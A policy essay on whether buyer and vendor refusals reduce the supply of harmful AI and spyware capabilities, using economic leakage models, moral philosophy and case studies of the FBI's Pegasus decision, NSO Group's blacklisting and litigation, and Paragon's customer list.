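# Whether one party's refusal keeps a harmful AI capability off the market

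## Who can refuse, and when a refusal reduces supply

Some AI systems and older surveillance tools can do serious harm if the wrong person uses them. Companies and governments sometimes refuse to buy or sell them because they think the harm would be too great or the user is too dangerous. Whether a refusal keeps the capability from anyone else depends on rival sellers, other buyers and the law.

When the FBI decided not to use Pegasus, phone-hacking software made by the Israeli company NSO Group, NSO still had its product and engineers and could still sell to its other government customers. This was a *buyer refusal*, in which a customer decides not to buy or use a capability but the vendor can still sell it to others. In a *vendor refusal*, a supplier decides not to sell to some customer, or not to allow some use, but rival suppliers can still do so, as other AI companies did for the Pentagon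 after its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Substitution* occurs when the refused party replaces its lost supplier or customer with another. *Leakage* is the share of the refused sale that takes place anyway through other parties, and *delay* is the time between the refusal and when a comparable substitute becomes available.

A government can refuse to buy a capability, as any customer can, but it can also pass laws that bind every company under its jurisdiction. It usually does this through an *export control*, a law that requires a government licence to supply listed goods, software or services to certain countries or users. The US Commerce Department also keeps the *Entity List*, which names parties that companies need a licence to supply with US goods and technology. Neither measure stops a foreign firm that makes an equivalent product without American technology.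 Both also depend on sellers knowing who their buyers are, so *know-your-customer (KYC) rules* require sellers to identify a customer, and often the intended use, before supplying it. These controls are least effective against an *intermediary*, a broker, reseller or proxy between the maker of a capability and its final user. Smugglers have moved export-controlled AI chips through such companies.

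How much a vendor can take back after a sale depends on the form of the product. A *hosted model* runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, so whichever company runs it can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that anyone can download, and the developer cannot take back copies that have already been downloaded.

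### What one buyer's refusal does to the total

A factory can make only a limited number of chips a month, and a chip that one customer turns down can go to another. If a buyer cancels an order for one chip, there is one chip too many at the old price, so the price falls. Producers then make slightly fewer chips and other buyers buy slightly more, and the price stops falling when these two changes add up to one chip.

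How they divide it depends on how strongly each side reacts to price. Let e_s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output falls when the price falls by 1%. Let e_d be the size of the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which other buyers' purchases rise for the same fall. Output and purchases were equal to begin with, so 1% of one is the same number of units as 1% of the other, and the producers' share of the adjustment is

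e_s / (e_s + e_d)

Total sales fall by e_s / (e_s + e_d) of a unit. The rest, e_d / (e_s + e_d), goes to somebody else and is the leakage. If e_s is 0.5 and e_d is 1.5, total sales fall by 0.5 / 2, or a quarter of a unit, and leakage is 75%.

This applies to small customers as well as big ones. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, derive an equivalent formula in which the size of the buyer drops out. As the market grows, one buyer's effect on the price shrinks towards zero, but the number of other buyers who react to that tiny change grows at the same rate, so their combined reaction stays the same size. The result isn't intuitive to most people. When Kaufmann and colleagues asked 2,000 American consumers how a change in their own consumption would affect the total, 54% expected a one-to-one effect and 38% a smaller one.

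The elasticity of supply, e_s, probably matters most for chips. If a maker can easily add or cut production, a buyer's refusal lowers output by nearly the amount refused. If its factories already run at capacity and customers are queuing, e_s is close to zero and the refused chip goes to the next customer. The same happens under a binding cap. If a government licenses a fixed number of chips for export to a country, a buyer there who declines its allotment frees it for another buyer. Over a long enough period, however, *How much does consumption affect production?*, an essay about chickens, argues that supply becomes almost perfectly elastic, because producers eventually build whatever capacity buyers will pay for. On that view, a refusal that other buyers almost entirely offset this year could still mean fewer factories in ten years, though this doesn't help if the concern is who has the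 chips this year.

When a buyer switches to a more careful supplier, other buyers' responses can offset the benefit too. Kaufmann and colleagues model a market with a clean and a dirty version of the same good. They find that when the supply of the clean version is fixed, each extra purchase of it raises its price and pushes another buyer to the dirty one. Similarly, an agency that left a careless cloud provider for a careful one whose data centres were full would push another customer to the careless provider.

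A supplier can also take units off the market, and then the formula turns round. The price rises, rival producers make more, and leakage is e_s / (e_s + e_d): 25% with the numbers above, where the buyer's refusal leaked 75%. The two rates always add up to one, so a market in which boycotts accomplish little is one in which cuts in production accomplish a lot. (This holds only if the supplier really makes less. One that turns away a customer and ships the same chip to somebody else has changed who gets it and nothing more.)

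This is hard to quantify even for oil, whose elasticities economists have estimated for decades, and figures for spyware or AI chips would be rougher. Ivey Energy Centre's *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022) calculates leakage of about 23% for oil left in the ground in Alberta, and cites another estimate of 65% for a similar case.

Leakage through prices has a remedy, at least in theory. *Partners Not Rivals*, a Resources article on American oil policy, points out that if demand and supply fall by the same amount, the price doesn't change, so nobody outside the arrangement has a reason to buy or produce more. Asheim and Harstad's *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* adds that treaties limiting only demand make the good cheaper, which increases what a country gains by defecting. A boycott of a dangerous but scarce input would likewise lower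 its price for governments that didn't join.

Unlike a refusal to buy chips, a police force's refusal of a tool hosted on the vendor's own servers doesn't free a unit for another buyer, because serving one more customer costs the vendor almost nothing. The force's own use disappears and nobody takes its place. Everyone else who wants the tool can still have it, unless the refusal leaves the vendor unable to cover its fixed costs, meaning the engineers, servers and research it must pay for however many customers it has.

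Suppose the vendor's fixed costs are 60 a year and ten customers each pay 8 a year, for a total revenue of 80. One refusal lowers revenue to 72 and a second lowers it to 64, but the vendor keeps serving the other customers. A third refusal lowers revenue to 56, which is below its costs, so the vendor closes and the remaining seven customers lose the tool too.

Moral philosophers have used the case of meat to debate whether a refusal is worth anything when the customer can't tell if it will be the one that reduces supply. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) sets out the standard argument that it is. If a shop reorders chickens in batches of 50, a purchase has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering an order for 50, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the shop's orders. Budolfson objects that one person's expected effect needn't equal the average effect, because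 supply chains have slack and a buyer who knows this knows that the threshold for a new order is probably far away. McMullen and Halteman answer that a shopper can't infer anything about where the threshold lies from knowing that slack exists.

They may well be right about chickens. Budolfson's point has more force for a software vendor with ten customers, because the customers may know a good deal about each other. If each of the other nine refuses independently with probability 0.2, there is a 30% chance that exactly two of them refuse, in which case the tenth customer's refusal denies the tool to the other seven. The expected number of other users it denies the tool to is therefore about two. If each of the nine refuses with probability 0.02, the chance drops to just over 1% and the expected number to less than a tenth of a user. The example also favors the refusers, because before closing,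 the vendor could break even by charging its seven remaining customers 8.60 each, find an eighth customer, or keep operating on investors' money.

Once a developer has released software for download, later refusals don't affect its supply. Declining to use it doesn't free up a copy for someone else, and existing copies remain usable even if the developer loses revenue or closes. A user who declines to run an open-weight model prevents whatever harm that user would have done. Only the developer could have prevented other people from using the model, by refusing to release it.

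### When every supplier has to refuse

A refused customer needs only one willing seller. Suppose eight companies could supply a capability and each independently refuses with probability 0.9. The probability that all eight refuse is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so a customer who asks them all has a 57% chance of finding a seller. For a 90% chance that all eight refuse, each would have to refuse with probability 0.987.

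Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem in which several agents can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent acts on its own imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. A harmful step goes ahead if the most optimistic agent wrongly judges it beneficial, and that agent's error is likely to be larger when there are more agents. With N independent agents who each err with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For eight agents and p = 0.1, this is the 57% above. In one of the paper's examples, the agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a clearly harmful step has a true value of −1. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes the step is about a half.

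This model assumes that every supplier means well. Real companies also want the money, so they can sell even when they judge the harm correctly. Their decisions also aren't independent, because when seven suppliers have refused, the eighth has a desperate customer and no competition. The 43% figure therefore looks optimistic for a valuable deal.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool what they know. Each agent can also reason that if it is the only one in favour, it has probably misjudged, and so require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the right threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Or agents can keep their own opinions but defer to the group on whether to act. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference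 the following February could agree on guidelines.

A shared norm makes it more likely that all eight suppliers refuse by raising each company's own probability of refusing. If each refuses with probability 0.99, all eight refuse 92% of the time. A shared law works by reducing the number of separate decisions. Suppose the eight companies sit in three countries, and each government forbids the sale with probability 0.9. Assuming the companies obey, only three decisions matter, and all three governments forbid the sale 73% of the time. A single law covering all eight companies would raise this to 90%. Its drawback is that all eight may sell in the remaining 10% of cases.

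Bostrom and colleagues warn about the three-country case. Where no international law applies, deferring to national law recreates the problem among countries, and the most permissive country decides. Some groups of exporting states have tried to deal with this through a *no-undercut rule*, under which members agree to consult any member that has denied a sale before approving it themselves.

Some dispute that acting alone is a problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the paper, relies on the paper's concession that, historically, a rule of conformity might have done more harm than good, since dissidents and whistleblowers also acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may better remember the lone actors who turned out to be right, and that past societies punished dissent so heavily that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. *Rational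 Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another reply, objects to treating the curse as inherent to agents, since careful ones can allow for their own fallibility. These points are fair for scientists and leakers but seem weaker for sales of spyware or military AI, where the lone actor collects a fee and there may be no heavy penalty to offset.

### What a delay is worth

A refusal can do good even when another supplier is certain to step in, because the substitute may take time to arrive. The simplest measure of that good is the harm avoided per month multiplied by the months of delay. If a capability would cause 10 units of harm a month and the customer needs four months to find another supplier, the refusal prevents 40 units of harm. It may therefore have been right despite eventual leakage of 100%, as long as the refuser lost less than the equivalent of 40 units by refusing. A less capable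 substitute increases the benefit. If it does only half the damage for its first six months, the refusal prevents another 30 units.

The multiplication is valid only if a delay reduces the total time the user has the capability. It does when the capability has a limited life, such as a hacking tool that stops working once phone makers fix the flaw it relies on. A four-month delay then means four fewer months of use. But if the user has one particular act in mind and can wait, the delay only postpones the act, and its value depends on what potential victims manage to do in the meantime.

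Substitution usually isn't certain, so delay is only part of a refusal's value. In the example with eight suppliers, the other seven all refuse with probability 0.48. One company's refusal therefore has nearly an even chance of blocking the sale for good, and otherwise it delays the customer. If the capability would be useful for 24 months at a harm of 10 a month, and a replacement takes four months, the expected harm avoided is 0.48 × 240 plus 0.52 × 40, or about 136. Even though a customer in this market finds a seller more often than not, a company that assumed "somebody else will sell it anyway" would be wrong almost half the time.

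### "If I don't, someone else will"

That sentence is the commonest defence of selling, and Glover (1975) gave it a careful philosophical treatment. Most people, he thought, are disinclined to take the argument very seriously when they consider particular cases. Yet it is very hard to fault if moral decisions should turn on their consequences. Spelled out for a supplier, it runs roughly like this:

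1. If I refuse this customer, another supplier will serve it.
2. The customer will then do the same harm that it would have done with my product.
3. An act is wrong only if it leaves things worse than they would otherwise have been.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to sell.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) shows why the third premise is a problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If an act has bad results when enough people perform it, but no single performance makes a difference, consequentialism seems unable to condemn any individual performance.

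Glover kept the third premise. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on his paper, he held that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people claim to be in this situation far more often than they are. One source of error is what he called a size illusion, as when a donor notices that a gift won't end a famine and concludes that it won't help anybody. The buyer's version of the argument often makes the same mistake. A city that turns down face recognition spares its own residents from being scanned, even if the vendor sells it elsewhere.

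Another error is to count a tiny contribution as zero. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but each bandit leaves with a hundred beans, which is a whole lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a lunch's worth of harm. He treated elections separately because they have a sharp threshold, and votes beyond the winning one change nothing. The vendor with fixed costs of 60 also has a sharp threshold, so Glover's reasoning about the bandits doesn't apply to it.

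The replies from delay and from cost both dispute the second premise. According to the reply from delay, a customer that has to wait four months does four months' less harm. According to the reply from cost, the second-choice supplier may be more expensive or worse, or may want payment up front, and some customers will then buy less or give up. Both replies depend on the facts, and they fail when an equally good rival is ready to sign the same week. They are strongest when there are few suppliers and switching is slow, so the strength of a vendor's case against selling can change from year to year.

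A refusal may also set an example that affects whether another supplier steps in. The Pomona notes describe what Glover called spirals, in which a party that loses votes looks like a lost cause and so loses more. A vote that can't win the seat may still slow that decline. A public refusal might start a spiral among suppliers by making the next refusal easier to defend to shareholders. It could equally alert a more eager rival to the unmet demand.

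Laboratory evidence gives the optimistic version some support. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish choices. The 2017 working paper reports that subjects did not use the excuse where a social norm already classed the selfish act as immoral, and were more inclined to act selfishly where no norm existed. The published abstract says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm having a limiting effect. Kaufmann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did behave less morally when someone else would have brought about the same outcome. If norms do limit the excuse, an early refusal could matter mainly by helping to create one before people in the trade come to see the sale as normal.

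The complicity reply rejects the third premise. On this view, a supplier whose product does the harm has taken part in it, even if a rival's product would have done the same. McMullen and Halteman report two versions of this argument that philosophers have applied to eating meat. Elizabeth Harman asks whether a buyer acts wrongly by jointly causing harm, even though the single purchase is neither necessary nor sufficient for that harm. Adrienne Martin argues that the wrong lies in belonging to a group of consumers whose function is to signal demand. Many people who would never work in a chemical weapons laboratory, one of the cases in the Pomona notes, seem to reason similarly, since they know that someone else will take the job.

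Avoiding complicity may well be a sufficient reason for a company to refuse, but it has no bearing on whether the refusal reduces supply. The customer may soon get the same capability from another supplier.

Glover also raised a problem with his own view. If people believed that harmful acts are fine whenever they make no difference, they would convince themselves that their own acts make none. A vendor offered a large contract, for example, has a strong incentive to overestimate how quickly a rival would take it.

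### Leaving, or staying to argue

So far this section has considered only dealing and refusing to deal. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a dissatisfied customer or member can either leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and press for change, which he called *voice*. A supplier that loses a customer learns that something is wrong, but often not what. Voice gives the supplier more information, but it takes more effort, and others share the benefit without sharing the effort.

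Leaving an organization can weaken the pressure on it to improve. When the parents who care most about a failing school move their children to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to have forced an improvement. Similarly, if a surveillance vendor's scrupulous customers leave first, the remaining customers may ask fewer questions, with nobody left to demand audits or a say in who else may buy. Suppliers also have to choose between leaving and staying to bargain. An AI company that keeps a military customer can continue to negotiate how its model may be used, while one that drops the customer may be replaced by a rival willing to sign an *"any lawful use" term*, which lets the customer use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the vendor.

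Hirschman also saw that complaints carry more weight when customers can threaten to leave. While all ten customers in the example are paying, a complaint from one puts only 8 of the vendor's 80 in revenue at risk, and the vendor can ignore it. After two have left, revenue is 64 against costs of 60, and any one of the remaining eight could close the business by leaving. The first two refusals took the tool away from nobody else, but they gave each remaining customer a threat that the vendor has to take seriously. Whether those customers use it depends on whether they want anything changed.

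## The FBI's decision not to use Pegasus, and what NSO Group did next

In July 2021 the FBI decided not to use Pegasus in criminal investigations. It had already paid NSO Group for a licence, tested the software and begun planning how to use it. This is probably the clearest case on record of a buyer refusing, because The New York Times later sued for the FBI's internal documents and obtained dozens of them.

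Pegasus lets its operator copy the data on someone else's phone, track its location and take over its camera and microphone without the owner clicking on anything, according to a letter that two Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee (2022) sent to the FBI's director. Feldstein and Kot (2023) explain in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* that these "zero-click" attacks rely on flaws in Apple's or Google's operating systems. Phone makers repair such flaws when they find them, so a government that has bought Pegasus depends on NSO for updates and technical support. NSO can therefore cut a customer off, as the provider of a hosted model can.

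The ordinary version of Pegasus reportedly couldn't hack phones with US numbers, but a second version, Phantom, could. EPIC's *FBI Purchased and Tested Phone-Hacking Spyware “Pegasus” for Domestic Surveillance* (2022) notes that NSO marketed Phantom exclusively to US agencies, so the US government was its only market.

### The purchase, the tests and the decision

Most accounts date the FBI's purchase to 2019, though CPO Magazine's *FOIA Request Reveals FBI Drew up Plans To Use Pegasus Spyware* puts it in 2018. The FBI reportedly held an active licence for about two years and paid NSO about $5 million. During that time, lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department debated whether the FBI could legally use Phantom on people in the United States, and NSO's engineers kept in touch with FBI staff about technical details that might affect the legal analysis. According to Gizmodo, the talks continued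 despite several reports that governments had used Pegasus against activists and political opponents.

The FBI's interest grew from late 2020. Its criminal investigators prepared briefs on the "assessment and evaluation of NSO tool for potential use in criminal investigations", which JURIST's *Released FBI documents show effort to deploy Pegasus spyware* quotes from the released papers. Officials also drew up guidelines for federal prosecutors on how to disclose the tool's use in court. A laboratory test would not require such guidelines, which matter only if defendants' lawyers are going to receive evidence from hacked phones.

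In July 2021, the FBI decided not to deploy Pegasus. It has never given an official reason, but FedScoop's *FBI tested and almost deployed controversial Pegasus spyware* reports that officials told the Times the decision was largely due to intense bad publicity about abuses by governments such as Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Hungary and India.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, gave Congress a different account in December 2021. He told Senator Ron Wyden that the FBI had acquired Pegasus for research and development, to learn how criminals and other adversaries might use it. After the Times published the papers, Wyden called this testimony misleading. An FBI spokeswoman, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Was America's FBI to Deploying Pegasus Spyware?* (2022), replied that the testimony was accurate and that the FBI had not used the product operationally in any investigation.

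Nothing in the released papers contradicts her on the second point, though they are heavily redacted. They support Wyden on why the FBI wanted the software, because an agency that only wanted to understand a threat wouldn't have spent months preparing to use the tool on suspects.

The FBI's decision against NSO's tool also didn't rule out testing and deploying similar ones, its lawyers wrote in a legal brief in the Times's lawsuit. AppleInsider's *FBI considered using Pegasus spyware for US domestic surveillance* reported in January 2022 that the FBI still had the Pegasus equipment at a site in New Jersey. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the FBI has since adopted a substitute. US courts are due to publish their first figures on live interception by hacking in 2029, for activity in 2028, and TechRepublic's *FBI Pegasus Records Expose a Blind Spot in US Spyware Oversight* notes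 that a tool under evaluation may never appear in such a count.

### The customers who kept their access

The refusal protected the people the FBI would have hacked with Phantom, at least from being hacked that way. It did not affect NSO's other customers or open a place for another government. The lost income was also small. The FBI's test licence brought in $5 million over two years, or $2.5 million a year. By one account, examined below in the part on NSO's own refusals, seven customers that NSO dropped had together been worth $80–100 million a year, or $11–14 million each on average, about five times as much as the FBI. NSO's larger loss was the prospect of a full operational contract, and perhaps of further American customers after it.

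Pegasus attacks continued after the FBI's decision. Someone used the spyware at least 226 times against journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, between June 2020 and November 2021, according to Knight First Amendment Institute figures cited in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). That campaign began before the decision and ended four months after it. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked a Serbian student activist's phone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026, but they didn't establish who. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) calls this hack the first confirmed Pegasus infection of 2026.

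If anything, the FBI's decision not to use Pegasus might have slightly helped the spyware's other users. Each additional operator gives Apple and outside researchers another chance to catch an exploit (attack code that uses a flaw), and fixing the flaw shuts out every customer who relies on that exploit. For example, Apple's updates have since disabled the exploit that the operator used in Serbia. Nobody seems to have measured how much one agency's absence reduces the chance of discovery, and for one cautious customer the effect is probably tiny.

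NSO had many other governments to sell to. Feldstein and Kot maintain an inventory of the trade at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They counted at least 74 governments that contracted with commercial firms for spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. They classed 44 of these as autocracies and 30 as democracies, and 56 of the 74 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. The count somewhat overstates the number of spyware buyers if some governments bought only forensics tools, which extract data from a phone that the police already hold. An earlier version of the inventory, from December 2020, had 65 governments, but the rise to 74 doesn't reliably measure growth, because they reorganized the inventory and had far more press coverage to use.

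Those governments can also change supplier. Hacking Team, an Italian company, had products in use in 41 countries in 2015, the year a data breach crippled it. Its German rival FinFisher had shut down by March 2022. Feldstein and Kot find that governments moved from these two to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. Some already had more than one supplier. Citizen Lab found Egyptian operators using Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on the same opposition politician's phone at the same time. A customer with both products would face almost no delay if it lost NSO.

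### The Entity List and NSO's money

US trade restrictions did NSO more harm than the FBI's decision not to use Pegasus. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List, along with Candiru and one firm each from Russia and Singapore. According to the department's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), it listed NSO and Candiru because they had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. By default, the department denies licences to supply NSO with items covered by US export rules.

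The listing restricts what NSO can buy, but it doesn't forbid foreign governments from buying Pegasus. It seems to have affected NSO mainly through finance and reputation. L3Harris, an American defence company, had been considering buying NSO, but the deal fell through after pressure from the US government. In August 2022 NSO laid off about 100 of its 700 employees and replaced its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, as CyberScoop's *Will spyware maker NSO Group’s struggles reduce use of its eavesdropping tech?* reports. Feldstein and Kot say that the blacklisting nearly bankrupted the company.

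That attribution is probably too simple, because NSO was already in trouble when it was listed, though the listing made it much harder for the company to recover. According to a December 2021 Bloomberg report, carried in The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash*, NSO had spent most of its money that year, and the listing was only weeks old by then. Much of the money went to drone monitoring and data analysis products meant to help the company move past the Pegasus scandal. NSO had also given up a lot of revenue by cutting off customers.

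It is also unclear whether fewer people had their phones hacked as a result. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab predicted in August 2022 that NSO's customers would "keep doing bad things with the tech", and the Serbian case more than three years later supports his prediction for at least one of them. Unlike the imaginary vendor in the previous section, NSO stayed in business by cutting staff and finding new investors. Scott-Railton did think other vendors might be affected, because their backers had seen an investment of this kind go badly wrong.

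### Two events in July 2021

In the month the FBI made its decision, sixteen media outlets published the Pegasus Project. Two of the project's partners, Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International, had gained access to a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected for targeting. Reporters matched more than a thousand of the numbers to people in over fifty countries, including 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials.

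The FBI's refusal can hardly explain what happened to NSO that autumn, because investors and other governments hadn't heard about it. The FBI had decided in private, and the public didn't learn of the decision until January 2022, when the blacklisting was two months old and most of NSO's cash was gone. The Pegasus Project, however, was news around the world, and Feldstein and Kot say the outrage it caused compelled the United States to blacklist NSO.

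If the officials who spoke to the Times were right, the outrage that led to the blacklisting was also a large part of why the FBI refused. The timing fits, since earlier reports of abuse hadn't stopped the FBI's talks with NSO, and its interest was still growing in the first half of 2021. But the lawyers had been arguing about Phantom for two years and might have blocked it anyway. So much of the record is redacted that outsiders can't tell whether the FBI would have gone ahead without the outrage.

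The FBI's choice could have mattered more than its fee suggests, because it may have removed an obstacle to blacklisting NSO in November 2021. Had FBI agents been using Phantom in live cases by then, the government would have been blacklisting a supplier its own investigators depended on, and somebody would presumably have objected. No published document shows that the refusal had this effect. The committee behind the listing draws its members from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The announcement doesn't name the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs, as a member.

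### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in the voice calls of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp, which neither buys nor sells spyware, sued NSO that October. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, traces the case from there. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court for Northern California, ruled that NSO had broken US and Californian computer-access laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. The following May a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

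In October 2025 Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or about $4 million. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, which is less than the FBI reportedly paid for its licence.

The injunction Hamilton issued with that ruling is a more serious threat. It bars NSO from making, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, directly or through an intermediary, and from creating accounts there. NSO must also destroy any code it already has for doing this. Unlike the FBI's refusal, the injunction applies whoever the customer is. NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. But NSO had good reason to exaggerate, because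 it was asking the judge to hold off, and it was still operating after the order took effect on 28 January 2026. The order also covers only WhatsApp, and Pegasus can get into phones in other ways.

The injunction has proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's investigators said that since January NSO had created at least 23 accounts and 34 groups for testing, and had sent malicious links in February and April. Jungco (2026), in *Meta*, reports that the links went to fewer than ten people, mostly in Jordan and Lebanon. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October 2026, without finding that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She ruled that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", because it relied on one investigator's statement and wouldn't disclose how he had linked the accounts to NSO.

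WhatsApp feared that an explanation would teach spyware makers how to avoid detection. Smalley (2026) notes in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 over a similar worry. A platform in this position can either expose its methods or leave a breach unpunished, and either choice makes the next breach easier. A way to show a judge such evidence without showing it to NSO might help, but neither company found one that satisfied it.

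NSO has appealed the findings of liability, the injunction and the damages to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The parties were still filing briefs in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), and the appeal remains undecided. NSO has had more success against suits by its victims. On 30 September 2026, another judge in the same district dismissed the El Faro journalists' suit for lack of jurisdiction. The journalists had argued that the attacks ran through computers in California. Their lawyers said they would appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

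### The customers NSO cut off

NSO has also refused to keep serving some customers. According to the Bloomberg report, it had shut down service to at least seven since 2019, which cost it $80–100 million in annual revenue. If that is right, NSO did far more to limit the use of Pegasus by cutting off these customers than the FBI did by declining to use it, because NSO took the tool away from governments that were already using it.

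The figure deserves some caution because it comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of the company, at a time when NSO was seeking a buyout by two American funds and would have wanted to look responsible. When Commerce blacklisted it, NSO also cited contracts it had ended with agencies that misused its products. Neither account names the customers, so nobody can trace what they did next. Some may have gone without, and others may have turned to Predator, which Feldstein and Kot describe as a favourite of many governments by 2023. Leakage from NSO's refusals could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%.

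NSO's transparency reports haven't settled the matter. In the one published in early 2026, NSO promises to respect human rights and to make its customers do the same. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, a news article from that time, found no concrete evidence in the report for either promise. Outsiders would need to know which customers lost access, when and why to tell whether NSO stops abuse early or waits until a newspaper finds it. The report also mentions NSO's participation in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and Britain on the responsible use of spyware. French and British officials protested that they had never invited NSO and that anyone could send a submission to the public consultation.

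How much NSO is able to refuse is also disputed. The company says that it doesn't know whom its clients target and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuse. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that documents from the WhatsApp case suggest NSO, rather than its customers, operated Pegasus. If so, NSO could have noticed abuses sooner than it admits and stopped them itself. Besides the customers' governments, Israel is also a check on NSO because it must license exports of Pegasus, but it has at various times approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Rwanda and Serbia.

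### New owners and the campaign to return

NSO has spent heavily to undo the blacklisting. Panagiotopoulos found at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024 and at least another $190,000 in 2025. For years the lobbying achieved very little. The Biden administration turned NSO away, and in May 2025 officials of Trump's National Security Council declined a meeting, saying NSO's lobbyists weren't forthcoming about why they wanted it.

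A change of owners gave NSO another route into the American market. In November 2025, as NSO was completing its sale to American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, it named David Friedman as chairman. Friedman had been Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel. He told Kahana (2025), in *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*, that the blacklisting was political and that he would work to have it lifted. He also hopes to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers. The chief executive, Yaron Shohat, stepped down soon afterwards, and the former majority owner, Omri Lavie, left too.

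Panagiotopoulos suggests that moving NSO into an American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the Entity List applies to foreign companies. NSO hasn't tested this, and the ordinary way off the list is a long review by several departments. NSO was still on the list in the middle of 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records no removals in the first half of the year. In June, Scott-Railton, quoted in Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026), remarked that NSO was making an excellent case for staying sanctioned. Friedman can at least reply by citing the October ruling that WhatsApp hadn't proved its allegations.

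The FBI's 2021 decision did not bar it from becoming an NSO customer again. In 2022 Wyden asked the FBI whether it might still use NSO's tools in the future, and in a brief that year the FBI left open the possibility of using similar products. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 is a firmer barrier. It restricts the federal government's use of commercial spyware, and the Trump White House reportedly doesn't plan to rescind it.

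## Paragon's contracts in Italy and the United States, and the role of spyware brokers

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli spyware company, tried to avoid NSO's troubles by deciding in advance which customers it would sell to. Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, founded it in 2019 with backing from Ehud Barak, a former prime minister. Its main product, Graphite, breaks into phones remotely, without the owner clicking on anything, and reads messages from encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp.

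While Paragon was still developing Graphite, it hired a Washington consultancy co-founded by Antony Blinken to help write its ethical commitments and plan its approach to American and European markets (Panagiotopoulos, *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, 2026). Paragon also sought a list of allied countries whose use of Graphite the US wouldn't object to. People familiar with the matter put the number at 35, mostly in the EU, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Paragon Solutions Spyware* (2023). Paragon's chairman, John Fleming, described the customers as "a select group of global democracies" in an interview cited in TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*.

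A vendor with a list like this refuses every government that isn't on it. Those governments could still buy from NSO or from Intellexa, the maker of Predator, so the list probably reduced Paragon's part in abuses more than it reduced the abuses themselves. The list was also good for Paragon's business. Packet Storm's *A $12 billion industry* describes how Paragon watched the US government blacklist NSO, took advice from well-connected Americans and then won the US government as a customer, which its rivals couldn't do. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was using Graphite by 2022, according to a New York Times report cited in Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025).

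### Graphite in Italy

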